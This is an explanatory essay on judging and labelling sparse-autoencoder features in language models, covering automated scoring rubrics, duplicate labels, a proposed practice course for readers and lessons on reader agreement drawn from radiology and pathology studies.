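In a control experiment, the points for promoted words helped distinguish a trained model's features from those of a shuffled one. The team shuffled the model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an SAE on the result. The language model Claude then wrote labels for the features and predicted their activity from the labels. The shuffled model's features had a higher median on this automated score than the real ones. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single word, such as "span" or "nature", which made them very easy to describe. Jermyn's scores favoured the real features, partly because the shuffled model's features earned no points for their effect on the next word.

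Adding the points together hides some of this information. The team considered features above 8 quite interpretable. A feature can reach 9 with middling marks for everything, or with full marks for confidence and activating words and one point for specificity, even if its effect on the output makes no sense. A researcher planning to steer the model would want to know which of these happened. The total also mixes the reader's confidence with facts about the feature.

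The 2024 scale used by Templeton and colleagues is shorter. A label scores 0 if it is irrelevant to the text and 1 if it relates only vaguely, or to a distant part of the text. It scores 2 if it fits the highlighted words loosely or fits something near them, and 3 if it fits the highlighted words cleanly. Claude 3 Opus applied the scale to about 1,000 activating examples for each of four features, and the team checked some of the scores by hand. The examples with the strongest activations scored very well, and those with weaker activations scored lower. The team had picked these four features because their meanings looked straightforward, so the results are weak evidence about features in general.

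The scale measures specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active), not sensitivity (whether the feature is active when the concept is present). Feature 4017, the invented "things past a time limit" feature, could score 3 on every passport and warranty and still fail to activate on half of all expired things. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged trouble measuring sensitivity. Researchers have since automated a test that generates new texts resembling a feature's activating examples and checks whether the feature activates on them. Many features that look interpretable often fail to activate on these new texts.

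*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes published online, raises another objection. The best-known of the four features, named after the Golden Gate Bridge, is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only the strongest activity, and the notes warn that it gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is a fair defence of studying the strong examples first, but it does not justify a label that omits that it applies only to them.

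Later researchers changed who does the scoring and what they expect in a label. EleutherAI, an open research group, estimated that its software could interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, for $1,300 to $8,500, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. It also reported that language models' explanations were similar to people's. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) drops the assumption that each unit encodes a single concept, and uses several concepts to describe a unit where necessary.

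*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) lists several problems with the automated scores themselves. A label can predict a feature's activity well without predicting what happens when someone alters the feature. Automated scores are also about the same for trained networks and networks with random weights, much as the 2023 control experiment had suggested. The early rubrics are still useful as starting points for new ones, but they need some changes.

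### When one label fits a hundred features

McCann complains that a label can be true of a feature and still fail to identify it. He analysed labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used only 235 different labels. They labelled 101 features "plural nouns", and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

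McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Nine such questions can identify one feature among 2⁹ = 512, and ten can identify one among 1,024. Identifying one among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50, bits.

Now suppose the guesser hears the label first. If it is "plural nouns", 101 candidates remain, and finding the right one takes another log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits. If only one feature has the label, nothing remains to ask. To get the average, multiply the bits left over for each label by the share of features that carry it, and add the results:

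Σ (n / 722) × log₂ n = 2.85 bits,

where n is the number of features with a given label. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101 / 722) × 6.66 = 0.93 bits, about a third of the total. The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what identification requires. On average, someone who has read the label is as uncertain as a person choosing blindly among about seven features.

The decimals are less reliable than the general pattern, since McCann's counts for the two models (470 and 277, with one duplicate) don't add up to 722. The calculation also ignores the feature's location in the network, which a researcher would normally know. The 101 plural-noun features are spread over 18 locations, so knowing both the label and the location leaves five or six candidates on average. As McCann says, some repetition may occur because the model represents the same concept at several layers.

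Still, the experts often knew more than their labels conveyed. They wrote an extra note for 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except". For the plural-noun features, they mentioned algebra in one note, scientific writing in another, and several languages in a third. Users don't see this information if software displays only the label. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide even more often, but he has not measured this.

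The usual automated score can't detect the problem, because it tests a label against one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts the activity of each of the 101 features well, it can earn 101 high scores. McCann proposes a different test, called discrimination scoring:

1. Find the eight features most similar to the one in question, meaning those active on many of the same texts.
2. For each of the eight, choose four pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates the original feature but not its neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the original.
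3. Give a language model the label and have it estimate how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Count how often the correct text in the pair gets the higher estimate. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would produce.

Suppose feature 4017 has a neighbour that is active on things about to expire. One pair might be "the warranty ran out last year" and "the warranty runs out next week". The label "warranties and passports" doesn't help the language model choose between the two sentences, but "things past a time limit" fits only the first.

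McCann has not run this test, so nobody knows how well it works. It would cost roughly 32 times as much as an ordinary score. He also suggests a cheap alternative, dividing a label's ordinary score by the number of features that share it. A labeller could easily game this by adding a different meaningless word to each of the 101 labels. That would make them all unique and raise the divided score without improving the discrimination score.

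### A draft rule for labels

These problems suggest keeping the short label as a heading and requiring four entries beneath it.

- **Scope.** Describe the pattern, and give the range of activity over which the description holds. If the feature has two unrelated patterns, describe both. Check that the wording would separate the feature from its nearest neighbours.
- **Exceptions.** List activating examples that don't fit the description and fitting examples that fail to activate the feature. If there are none, state how many examples the reader checked.
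- **Effect on output.** Record what happened when someone forced the feature up and when someone forced it down, or write "not tested".
- **Confidence.** Give a percentage for a claim that another person can check, such as the claim that the next strong example will fit.

Here is the rule applied to the Golden Gate Bridge feature, using the published evidence. The percentages are invented for illustration.

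| Entry | Golden Gate Bridge feature |
|---|---|
| Scope | Strong activity: the bridge, in text or images and in several languages. Weak activity: also other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. |
| Exceptions | Almost none among the strongest examples. How often the feature misses a mention of the bridge: not measured. |
| Effect on output | Forced to ten times its maximum: the model starts to identify itself as the bridge. Forced down: not entered. |
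| Confidence | 95% that the next strong example concerns the bridge; 30% for the next weak one. |

The heading can stay "Golden Gate Bridge" because the scope entry now addresses the objection that the name fits only strong activity. The description of the feature's strong activity would also distinguish it from its close neighbours for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sites. The output entry relies on an experiment that set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside the model's normal operation. The experiment shows what the feature can do at that strength, but it is only weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use.

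Filling in four entries takes much longer than writing "plural nouns", and nobody will do it for millions of features. It would be reasonable for reference cases and for any feature that a safety claim depends on. No one has tested whether readers who follow this rule agree more with each other, or predict a feature's activity better, than readers who write a three-word label.

### What a rubric should leave open

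Researchers can also write criteria too early. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn argued that interpretability is still too young to rely on standard measurements. They accept that numbers are useful, and Jermyn scored features with the 14-point rubric. But they worry that researchers will define a metric and measure it very carefully without ever establishing that it tracks the property they care about.

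They give an example from their own group, which tried a new way of training SAEs and got promising summary statistics. The researchers realized the statistics were misleading only later, when they looked at the features themselves.

Olah and Jermyn think statistics work best when scientists already know which few hypotheses to compare. A nineteenth-century physicist could have rigorously compared explanations of the Sun's energy and still missed the right one, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. In a young field, researchers first have to find out what the possibilities are, and a single number does little to help them do that.

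Researchers still have to decide which observations to believe. Olah and Jermyn propose relying on the "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or a product of the measuring method, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Robert Hooke needed no significance test when he saw cells through a microscope in the seventeenth century. The cells would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and not mentioned them.

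Their own counterexample is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Some methods produce striking, highly structured maps, but most of the structure comes from the original image. If a map of a dog photograph shows a crisp outline of a dog, that structure is real, but it was already in the photograph and may reveal almost nothing about the network.

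The two annotators in the BERT study made a similar mistake, since the patterns they saw were real but appeared just as readily for random directions. Researchers who have a strong impression of structure therefore also need to rule out every less interesting source of it. They can often do this by experiment, for instance by repeating the observation on a network with shuffled weights. If the pattern still appears, it did not come from what the network learned.

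Olah and Jermyn admit that researchers can very easily fool themselves with qualitative work. Their standard also suits discoveries better than routine labelling. Few features are as striking as Hooke's cells, and two readers may disagree about which ones are. Once a reader has two or three candidate labels for a feature, the hypotheses are few and well defined, and Olah and Jermyn themselves think numbers work well in that situation.

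A rubric can be strict about evidence, specifying how many examples readers see, which levels of activity the examples come from, which control comparisons readers make, and how they record exceptions. It should be looser about ideas. Readers need to be free to propose and name a pattern that no existing category covers, or to object that the feature is the wrong unit and that the real pattern is spread over several features. Even a well-designed list of categories, such as the five that Kim and colleagues gave their experts for diagnosing labels, can only cover problems someone has already thought of.

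The simplest option is to include a space for unscored comments. An expert noted that one of the plural-noun features in McCann's collection was active mainly on objects in prepositional phrases, and added "not sure if spurious". A confidence score of 1 out of 3 would have recorded the doubt but not what it was about.

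## Teaching new readers

Reference cases and rubrics only help people who have learned to apply them, and people can practise for years without learning. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of their careers on opposite sides of this problem, Klein studying experts with impressive intuitions, such as fire commanders, and Kahneman showing how intuitions go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that practice produces skill under two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues to the right answer, even if nobody can name them, and the learner must have enough opportunity to learn those cues, which usually means many cases and good feedback.

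Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a course for newcomers.

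An early twentieth-century physician in the same article also had plenty of practice but got misleading feedback. He often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling the patient's tongue. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so his examinations spread the disease and his predictions came true. A reader has a milder version of this problem when checking the label "expired documents" against twenty more of the texts that most strongly activate feature 4017, the invented feature for things past a time limit. The new texts come from the same top end of the activation range as the old ones, so they will nearly always seem to confirm the label.

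The reader will probably feel sure of it, too, because twenty similar snippets are repetitive evidence. According to Kahneman and Klein, people's confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is, so evidence that is both flimsy and repetitive makes them overconfident.

Interpretability researchers have almost ideal conditions for learning to predict whether a feature activates on a new sentence. The answer is a regular fact about the network, and a computer can give it in seconds. But the computer can't tell a reader what to call the feature, or whether it is the right unit to study. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not others. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Interpretability readers could easily become good at predicting activity without becoming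 good at the other parts of their work.

### Learning to see, or learning to agree

In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi describes how learning to read X-rays feels to the learner. He imagines a medical student taking a course on lung disease, who watches shadows on a screen while a radiologist discusses them with assistants in technical language. At first the student can see only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making up the rest. After some weeks, the student starts to forget about the ribs and see the lungs. Eventually the student can also see scars and signs of disease, and the experts' remarks make sense.

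Jha's *The Tacit-Explicit Connection* quotes another of Polanyi's examples. A psychiatrist's students had watched a patient have a mild fit and were debating whether it was epileptic. The psychiatrist told them it was, but added, "I cannot tell you how to recognize it". They would learn that from more experience. Polanyi thought the psychiatrist relied on many small clues while attending to the whole, and so could not list them. He also thought learners understand more deeply by going back and forth between the details and the whole.

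Both stories describe something real about expertise, but neither describes checking the expert. The nurses' judgments could be compared with a blood test, while Polanyi's students had only the word of a senior colleague. A student who learns to recognize epilepsy may feel exactly the same as one who learns to say what the psychiatrist would say. To tell which has happened, a teacher needs to test the student on new cases, using answers that don't come from the expert.

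### What pigeons learned from food pellets

Pigeons can't follow a lecture or defer to an expert, so an experiment with them shows how much a reader can learn from feedback alone. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, showed four birds microscope pictures of breast tissue, half of them cancerous. The birds classified each picture by pecking a blue or yellow button and got a food pellet if they were right. Each bird trained on 24 pictures at a time, with 144 trials a day. On the first set, the birds improved from chance (50% correct) to about 85% in 15 days.

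The birds could have done this from memory, since pigeons can remember more than 1,800 images. The team therefore added 24 new pictures, and rewarded either answer on those so that the birds couldn't learn the answers from the test. The birds classified 87% of the familiar pictures correctly and 85% of the new ones.

The cancerous samples tended to be darker, with more contrast, so a bird could have scored well by judging brightness. To check for this, the team trained four other birds on single-colour versions of the pictures with the brightness evened out. They learned these too, and did better than chance on new pictures, but worse than the birds trained in full colour.

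The last experiment used mammograms (breast X-rays) of lumps that even radiologists find hard to classify. After 80 days of training, two birds were about 80% correct on the training images and the other two about 60%. On new images, the four averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days. The best two birds had apparently memorized the pictures, but a teacher who tested them only on the training images would have concluded that they could recognize cancerous lumps.

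The same could happen to people who learn from a fixed collection of features. They may remember that the feature with the passports was "things past a time limit", or notice that all the bad examples came from one SAE. However, the pigeon experiments are weak evidence about the harder parts of a reader's job. A pathologist chose fairly clear tissue samples and supplied the answers, and the birds had only two categories, neither of which they had to invent or put into words.

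### A day of lectures on mammograms

Doctors describe mammograms in a standard vocabulary called BI-RADS, which has terms for the edges of a lump and for the shape and spread of calcium specks, plus a final category for how suspicious the findings look overall. In *Does Training in the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS) Improve*, Bassett, Lewis and colleagues (2002) tested 23 practising doctors before and after a day of lectures on the vocabulary. The doctors read 54 lesions, 19 of them cancers. Three experienced breast imagers agreed on the reference descriptions, and tissue examination established which lesions were cancer.

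| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts on the edges of lumps (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Agreement on the shape of calcium specks (kappa) | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Agreement on the final category (kappa) | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Cancers the doctors would biopsy | 73% | 88% |
| Harmless lesions the doctors would biopsy | 43% | 51% |

The average doctor recommended a biopsy for about three more of the 19 cancers and about three more of the 35 harmless lesions. The team found no net change in the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. The doctors had become more willing to recommend a biopsy and more consistent in their terms, but not measurably better at telling cancer from harmless tissue. The lower threshold for biopsy may still have been a good outcome, since a missed cancer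 usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

The experts whom the doctors learned to match did not always agree with each other. AuntMinnie's *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002), a trade report on the course, gives the experts' kappas as 0.57 for the edges of lumps and 0.44 for the shape of calcium specks. For the final category "probably benign", their kappa was 0.04, hardly better than chance. The trainees therefore had little room to improve on some judgments.

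Eleven of the doctors took the test again two or three months later, and most had kept their gains. But they saw the same 54 lesions each time. As with the pigeons, only new cases could have shown how much of the improvement was skill rather than memory of those particular lesions.

### Test sets with answers

Radiologists who screen women without symptoms get little useful feedback from ordinary work because few of the women have cancer. *Look how far we have come* (Trieu, Mello-Thoms and colleagues, 2023) gives a rate of roughly 8 to 15 in every 1,000 in wealthy countries. A reader in Australia who looks at the required minimum of 2,000 mammograms a year will see perhaps 16 to 30 cancers, and may not hear about a missed one until the next screening, one to three years later.

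Test sets give readers this experience in less time. The UK scheme, PERFORMS, began in 1991 and is compulsory for every reader in the national screening programme. Australia's BREAST scheme followed in 2011. A typical BREAST set has 60 cases, about 20 of them with cancer, and takes about two hours, according to *Radiologist Self-training*, a study of the scheme. Readers can therefore see about as many cancers in an afternoon as some colleagues see in a year. They mark where they think there is cancer and get their results when they finish.

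The scores reflect performance at work. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the test scores of 447 UK readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers at work had higher PERFORMS scores than readers who found few and raised many false alarms.

It is less clear whether the sets improve performance. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after their first BREAST set. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The 28 readers whose rate rose had started lower, at about 53, and reached 62, while the 13 whose rate fell went from 62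 to 55.

Chance could account for much of that. A reader with the median workload finds about 42 cancers in two years, and random variation would often change that count by six or seven, or about 8 per 10,000 women. Readers who did poorly in the first period by chance would tend to improve, and those who did well by chance would tend to get worse, whether or not they took a test set. An earlier study by the same team did compare participants with colleagues who had taken no test sets. The participants improved more, but they may also have been more motivated.

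One difference between the groups is harder to attribute to chance. On the test set, the readers who later improved had caught more of the cancers than the other group (a median of 92.5% against 85%) but correctly cleared fewer of the healthy women (66.5% against 83%). The two groups' ROC areas were about the same, so they again differed mainly in their thresholds.

Teachers can also move the threshold the other way, so that readers recall fewer women. In 2021 PERFORMS offered an optional set designed to help readers recognize harmless features, because too many healthy women were being called back. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 317 readers who also took the regular sets before and after it recalled significantly fewer women afterwards. The choice of practice cases can therefore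 shift a reader's threshold in either direction. A teacher of interpretability could shift it by accident, for example by using only practice features with a clear meaning, which would probably teach students to find a meaning in every feature.

### Standard films and an examination

For lung diseases caused by dust, doctors have both a shared set of reference images and a licence for readers. Coal dust, silica and asbestos can scar the lungs, and the scarring shows on a chest X-ray as many small shadows. The International Labour Organization (ILO) publishes standard X-rays with shadows of different kinds and densities. A reader puts a worker's X-ray beside them and picks the closest match, much as Morgan's astronomers did with stars. Written definitions exist too, but the standard images take precedence.

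The reader grades the density of the shadows from 0 to 3, then adds the other grade they seriously considered, if any. A reading of 2/1 means that the reader chose 2 but seriously considered 1, and 2/2 means that they seriously considered no other grade. With an extra step at each end, the scale has 12 points. The reader also records the size and shape of the small shadows, any large shadows, and changes to the lining of the lungs. These records describe the picture and are not a diagnosis, since other diseases can look similar.

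Interpretability readers could copy the second number with almost no extra work. Unlike a bare label, "Things past a time limit, considered: expired documents" shows the next reader where the doubt was.

After a 1969 law introduced regular X-rays for US coal miners, it became obvious that doctors classified the same films very differently. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) set up two levels of reader. Doctors could become A Readers by taking an approved course or submitting six films they had classified. To become B Readers, they had to pass an examination. They could prepare at a course run by the American College of Radiology, or at home with practice films and experts' readings. For decades, candidates classified 125 X-rays on film in six hours, and NIOSH scored their answers against an expert panel's. To stay certified, B Readers took a test of 50 films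 every four years. The examination now uses digital images.

The scheme now has far fewer B Readers than in the early 1990s. In April 2025 the US government sent dismissal notices to most of NIOSH's staff, including people who ran the miners' X-ray programme. The next month, a federal judge ordered the government to restore the programme.

A certificate shows that a doctor can match the panel under examination conditions, but asbestos litigation later showed that certified doctors may read differently when a law firm is paying. This kind of examination also depends on images that stay relevant. Features change with every new model, so an interpretability examination would have to test recurring kinds of problem, with new features each time.

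### How interpretability researchers learn now

Interpretability has no such examination. Newcomers learn from online tutorials, small projects and mentors, and much of the advice they get is about research in general.

*Research Taste Exercises* (Olah, 2021) is about choosing good problems. In the first exercise, a student lists some research ideas and a respected mentor rates each from 1 to 10. The student thinks about the ratings, then discusses any remaining disagreements with the mentor. Olah suggests this because properly testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get only a few real results a year to learn from. A mentor's rating is less reliable but much faster. In another exercise, the student notices when someone else tries an idea the student once had, and compares the outcome with their own expectation.

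Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises beginners to start with the skills that have the fastest feedback. A researcher may find a mistake in an experiment within minutes, but take weeks to learn whether a project was worth continuing and months to learn whether the original idea was good. He compares a mentor's answers to the labelled examples used to train a network, and suggests that students predict each answer before they hear it, then work out the reason for any mistake.

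Nanda lists spotting misleading interpretability results among the skills that are slow to learn. It may be slow mainly because no one has organized practice in it. An atlas could mix random directions in with real features, and students who tried to tell them apart would find out within a minute whether they were right.

Nanda and others recommend ARENA, a free set of programming tutorials, for learning technique. Students build a small language model, replace activations in one run with those from another to see what changes, and learn to use SAEs. MATS, a research programme, matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. Nanda has worked with about 60 of its scholars, according to the MATS profile *Neel Nanda*.

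| Training | Mainly teaches | How learners find out they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Olah's exercises | Taste | A mentor's rating, or another team's results |
| ARENA | Technique | The code fails or gives the wrong output |
| Short projects | Technique, and some reading of evidence | Their own follow-up experiments |
| MATS mentoring | Depends on the project | A mentor's comments, and results |

None of these has students read a long series of features with each reading scored. A MATS scholar may look at hundreds of features during a project without anyone counting how many they got right. By contrast, new readers at BreastScreen Australia must complete 2,000 practice readings before they report on their own, according to *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists*. They then get biopsy results every month and a personal report every three months.

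A mentor's ratings can also teach conformity. A student who learns to rate ideas as the mentor does also learns the mentor's mistakes, and neither may notice. Predicting the mentor's answers increases this risk because the student is directly practising imitation. Conformity could also be mistaken for success. After the BI-RADS course, doctors agreed more with the experts but were no better at separating cancers from harmless lesions.

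Olah warns that researchers' taste is heavily influenced by the people around them, and tells students to make the best case they can for a rival group's view. He also quotes the machine learning researcher Christian Szegedy, who said most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by respected mentors. Olah sees much truth in that but points out the survivorship bias, because the researchers who get asked for advice are the ones who defied their mentors and succeeded.

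A mentor may be the best source of quick feedback on research ideas, but students interpreting features can get better feedback by checking what the network does. A mentor's opinion is more useful after that, for questions that checking can't settle, such as which of two accurate labels is clearer.

### Do experts read features better?

Experience may not teach people to read features. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) found no clear advantage for experts over lay people in a study of InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in the Activation Atlas. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. They were right 92% of the time after seeing real photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic pictures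 (guessing would give 50%). Both groups did better with the real photographs.

That doesn't show that expertise in interpretability is useless. One of the two photographs activated the unit strongly and the other weakly, so anyone with normal eyesight could often pick the right one. Participants did not have to name the pattern, judge examples with middling activation or notice when there was no pattern.

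Experience seems to matter on a harder visual task. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, Chen (2016) gave 59 new UK mammogram readers the same difficult cases as 726 experienced ones. The new readers detected 72% of the cancers and the experienced readers 86%. Weaker readers leaving the job may explain some of the gap, but years of practice with feedback are a likely cause.

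Good comparisons for language models are scarce. Kim and colleagues tested only experts on SAE labels, so their study can't show what the experts had gained from experience. A study in which four grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero is more encouraging. The grandmasters tried some chess positions, studied the program's moves, and then did better on new positions. They learned from examples, without needing names for the concepts. But they were already among the best players in the world, and no comparison group practised without seeing the program's moves.

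### A practice course

The following course is a proposal, and no one has tested it. It uses 144 cases. Learners read 24 as a first test, 72 as practice in six sessions, 24 as a test at the end, and the last 24 ten weeks later. At 15 minutes for a practice case and ten for a test case, this takes 30 hours. Every set of 12 has the same mix:

| Kind of case | Number in each 12 |
|---|---|
| One clear pattern | 3 |
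| Two unrelated patterns in one feature | 2 |
| A suggested label that is too narrow | 2 |
| Two features that may be one concept | 1 |
| A random direction | 2 |
| A feature from a model with a planted answer | 2 |

The organizers should tell learners that problem cases are more common in training than in ordinary work, but should not tell them how many to expect in a session.

In each practice case, the learner goes through five steps:

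1. Study 20 texts from several levels of activity and write a label, or write "no pattern".
2. Read ten new texts and give a percentage chance that the feature is active on each.
3. See what the feature actually did on all ten.
4. Write a sentence that might prove the label wrong, and run it.
5. Revise the label, then read a teacher's comment and find out what kind of case it was.

For a pair of features, the learner predicts which of the two each new text will activate. These texts should come from a different collection than the first 20. In the BERT study, a pattern that looked convincing in one collection was often replaced by a different pattern in another, so a learner who trusts a false pattern will make bad predictions on the new texts. The number of active texts should vary from case to case, because if it is always five, learners will soon notice.

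Suppose a learner labels feature 4017 "expired documents" and gives it a 10% chance of being active on the yoghurt sentence, but it is active. One simple score is the squared difference between the stated chance and the result, where 1 means active and 0 means inactive. Lower scores are better. This prediction scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, whereas answering 50% to admit ignorance would have scored 0.25, so the penalty for misplaced confidence is heavy. The learner also finds out about the mistake while still remembering the reasons for it, and before the teacher has offered an opinion.

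During the tests, learners write labels and make predictions but get no feedback, for the same reason that the pigeons got food for either answer. All the test features must be new. Half of those in the final test should come from a model not used in the practice sessions, to check whether what learners have picked up applies beyond one model.

The organizers also need a comparison group that reads the same 72 practice cases without seeing any results. If both groups improve equally, practice caused the improvement, not feedback. The organizers should report how often readers reject random directions separately from how often they reject real features, because a reader who has merely become stricter will do more of both. Because ten predictions about one feature tend to be right or wrong together, a test with 240 predictions is effectively a test of 24 cases. With 20 readers in each group,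 the organizers could probably detect a large benefit from feedback, but they should not use the scores to rank individual readers.

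## Measuring agreement between readers

Readers who have taken the same course may still read the same case differently. In the 1940s, radiologists studying another question found out how large such differences can be.

The US Veterans Administration wanted to know which kind of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis in large groups of people. A team X-rayed about 1,200 people at one of the agency's institutions in four ways, from a 35-millimetre miniature to the full-size celluloid film that hospitals used. Five experts met several times to settle their terms, then read every film independently. Two or three months after finishing, they read the full-size films again. Birkelo and colleagues published the main report in 1947. Yerushalmy (1947), a statistician on the team, showed in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* how much the choice of the best method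 depended on who read the films.

One expert saw signs of tuberculosis on 50 of the 1,256 full-size films, and another saw them on 100. In the results of a third expert, Reader N, most of the apparent inadequacy of the 35-millimetre miniature films came from N's own inconsistency. On the miniatures, N missed 27% of the cases that N had called positive on the full-size films, but N's first reading of the full-size films also missed 22% of the cases that N called positive on the second reading of the same films. Before the rereading, five experts had each read four films of every person, for a total of 20 readings per person. Of the 262 people with at least one positive reading, only 21 were read as positive all 20 times.

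The radiologist Henry Garland took up the problem in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (Garland, 1949). According to *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (Lysen, 2023), a history of the episode, readers in the two reports differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. At least in the 1947 study, these percentages make sense only as shares of the films on which somebody saw disease. No reader in that study called more than 100 full-size films positive, so two readers could have disagreed on at most 200, or 16% of the total.

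Many radiologists did not believe the results applied to them, and Garland remarked that people had to take such a test themselves to fully recognize their own fallibility. Even a group of highly experienced readers varied as much as before when they reread a set of films. Disagreement has also persisted with technology newer than that of the 1940s. In *Reader variability in identifying pulmonary nodules*, nine radiologists from a large US lung-screening trial read 100 chest X-rays, and their kappa for whether a nodule was present was only 0.38.

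Lysen points out that radiology became known for its errors partly because its errors were easy to measure. An X-ray film stays the same, so anyone can read it again, whereas a doctor can't repeat last month's physical examination. Interpretability researchers have the same advantage, because they can store a feature's activating examples and show them to another reader, or to the same reader later.

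### 115 pathologists and 240 biopsies

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) ran one of the largest tests of this kind in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*. They drew 240 biopsies from more than 19,000 in the registries of two US states. They sampled randomly within each diagnosis but took extra cases of atypical hyperplasia (atypia) and carcinoma in situ to measure agreement on those more precisely. Three leading breast pathologists read all 240 cases independently, then resolved their disagreements in four day-long meetings.

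The team randomly divided the cases into four sets of 60, balanced for diagnosis and difficulty, and randomly assigned each participant one set. The 115 pathologists who finished came from eight states and produced 6,900 readings. They saw the same slides as the panel, one per case, and could take as long as they liked. Unlike Schnitt's readers in 1992, they received no shared criteria.

Overall, 75.3% of their readings matched the panel's final diagnosis, but the figure varied greatly between categories.

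| Panel's final diagnosis | Participants who matched it | Participants who chose something more severe | Participants who chose something less severe | Panel members' own first readings that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, no atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| Carcinoma in situ | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

The panel called one slide atypia. Of the 27 pathologists who read it, 13 agreed, nine called it harmless and five called it carcinoma in situ. A patient's treatment could therefore have depended on who read the slide.

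The overall figure isn't very informative by itself because it depends on the mix of cases. Atypia made up 30% of the test cases but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, so overall agreement would probably be higher in ordinary practice. If every test case had been atypia, overall agreement would have been 48%.

The panel's answers are also open to question. Its three members agreed unanimously on only 180 of the 240 cases before they met, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge having no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. They also repeated the analysis using the participants' most common answer for the 17 cases where it differed from the panel's final answer and the panel had initially been split. This change of reference barely affected the results.

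Pathologists also disagree with themselves about atypia. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites an experiment in which pathologists reread biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of carcinomas in situ, but for only 53% of atypia cases. Since many pathologists did not apply their own standard the same way twice, differences between pathologists' standards can't account for all the disagreement.

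### Correcting for chance

Suppose two readers judge whether a machine-generated label fits each feature in two different sets of 100. They agree on 88 features in each set.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say the label fits | 85 | 44 |
| Only the first reader says it fits | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second reader says it fits | 6 | 6 |
| Both say it doesn't fit | 3 | 44 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
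| Agreement expected by chance | 84% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised kappa to subtract the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C),

where A is the share of cases on which they agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance. The denominator is the most that they could gain over chance, so kappa is the fraction of that possible gain that they achieved.

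In set A each reader says yes to 91 features and no to 9. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes to 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.828 of the features and both would say no to 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.008. Adding these gives C = 0.836, so κ = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.27.

In set B, each reader says yes to half the items and no to the other half, so C is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ is (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76.

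Most of the agreement in set A comes from features whose labels obviously fit. Two readers who accepted nearly every label without looking would agree almost as often. The useful information is in the few features whose labels at least one reader rejected. The first reader rejected nine labels, and the second reader rejected only three of those. In set B, the second reader rejected 44 of the 50 that the first reader rejected.

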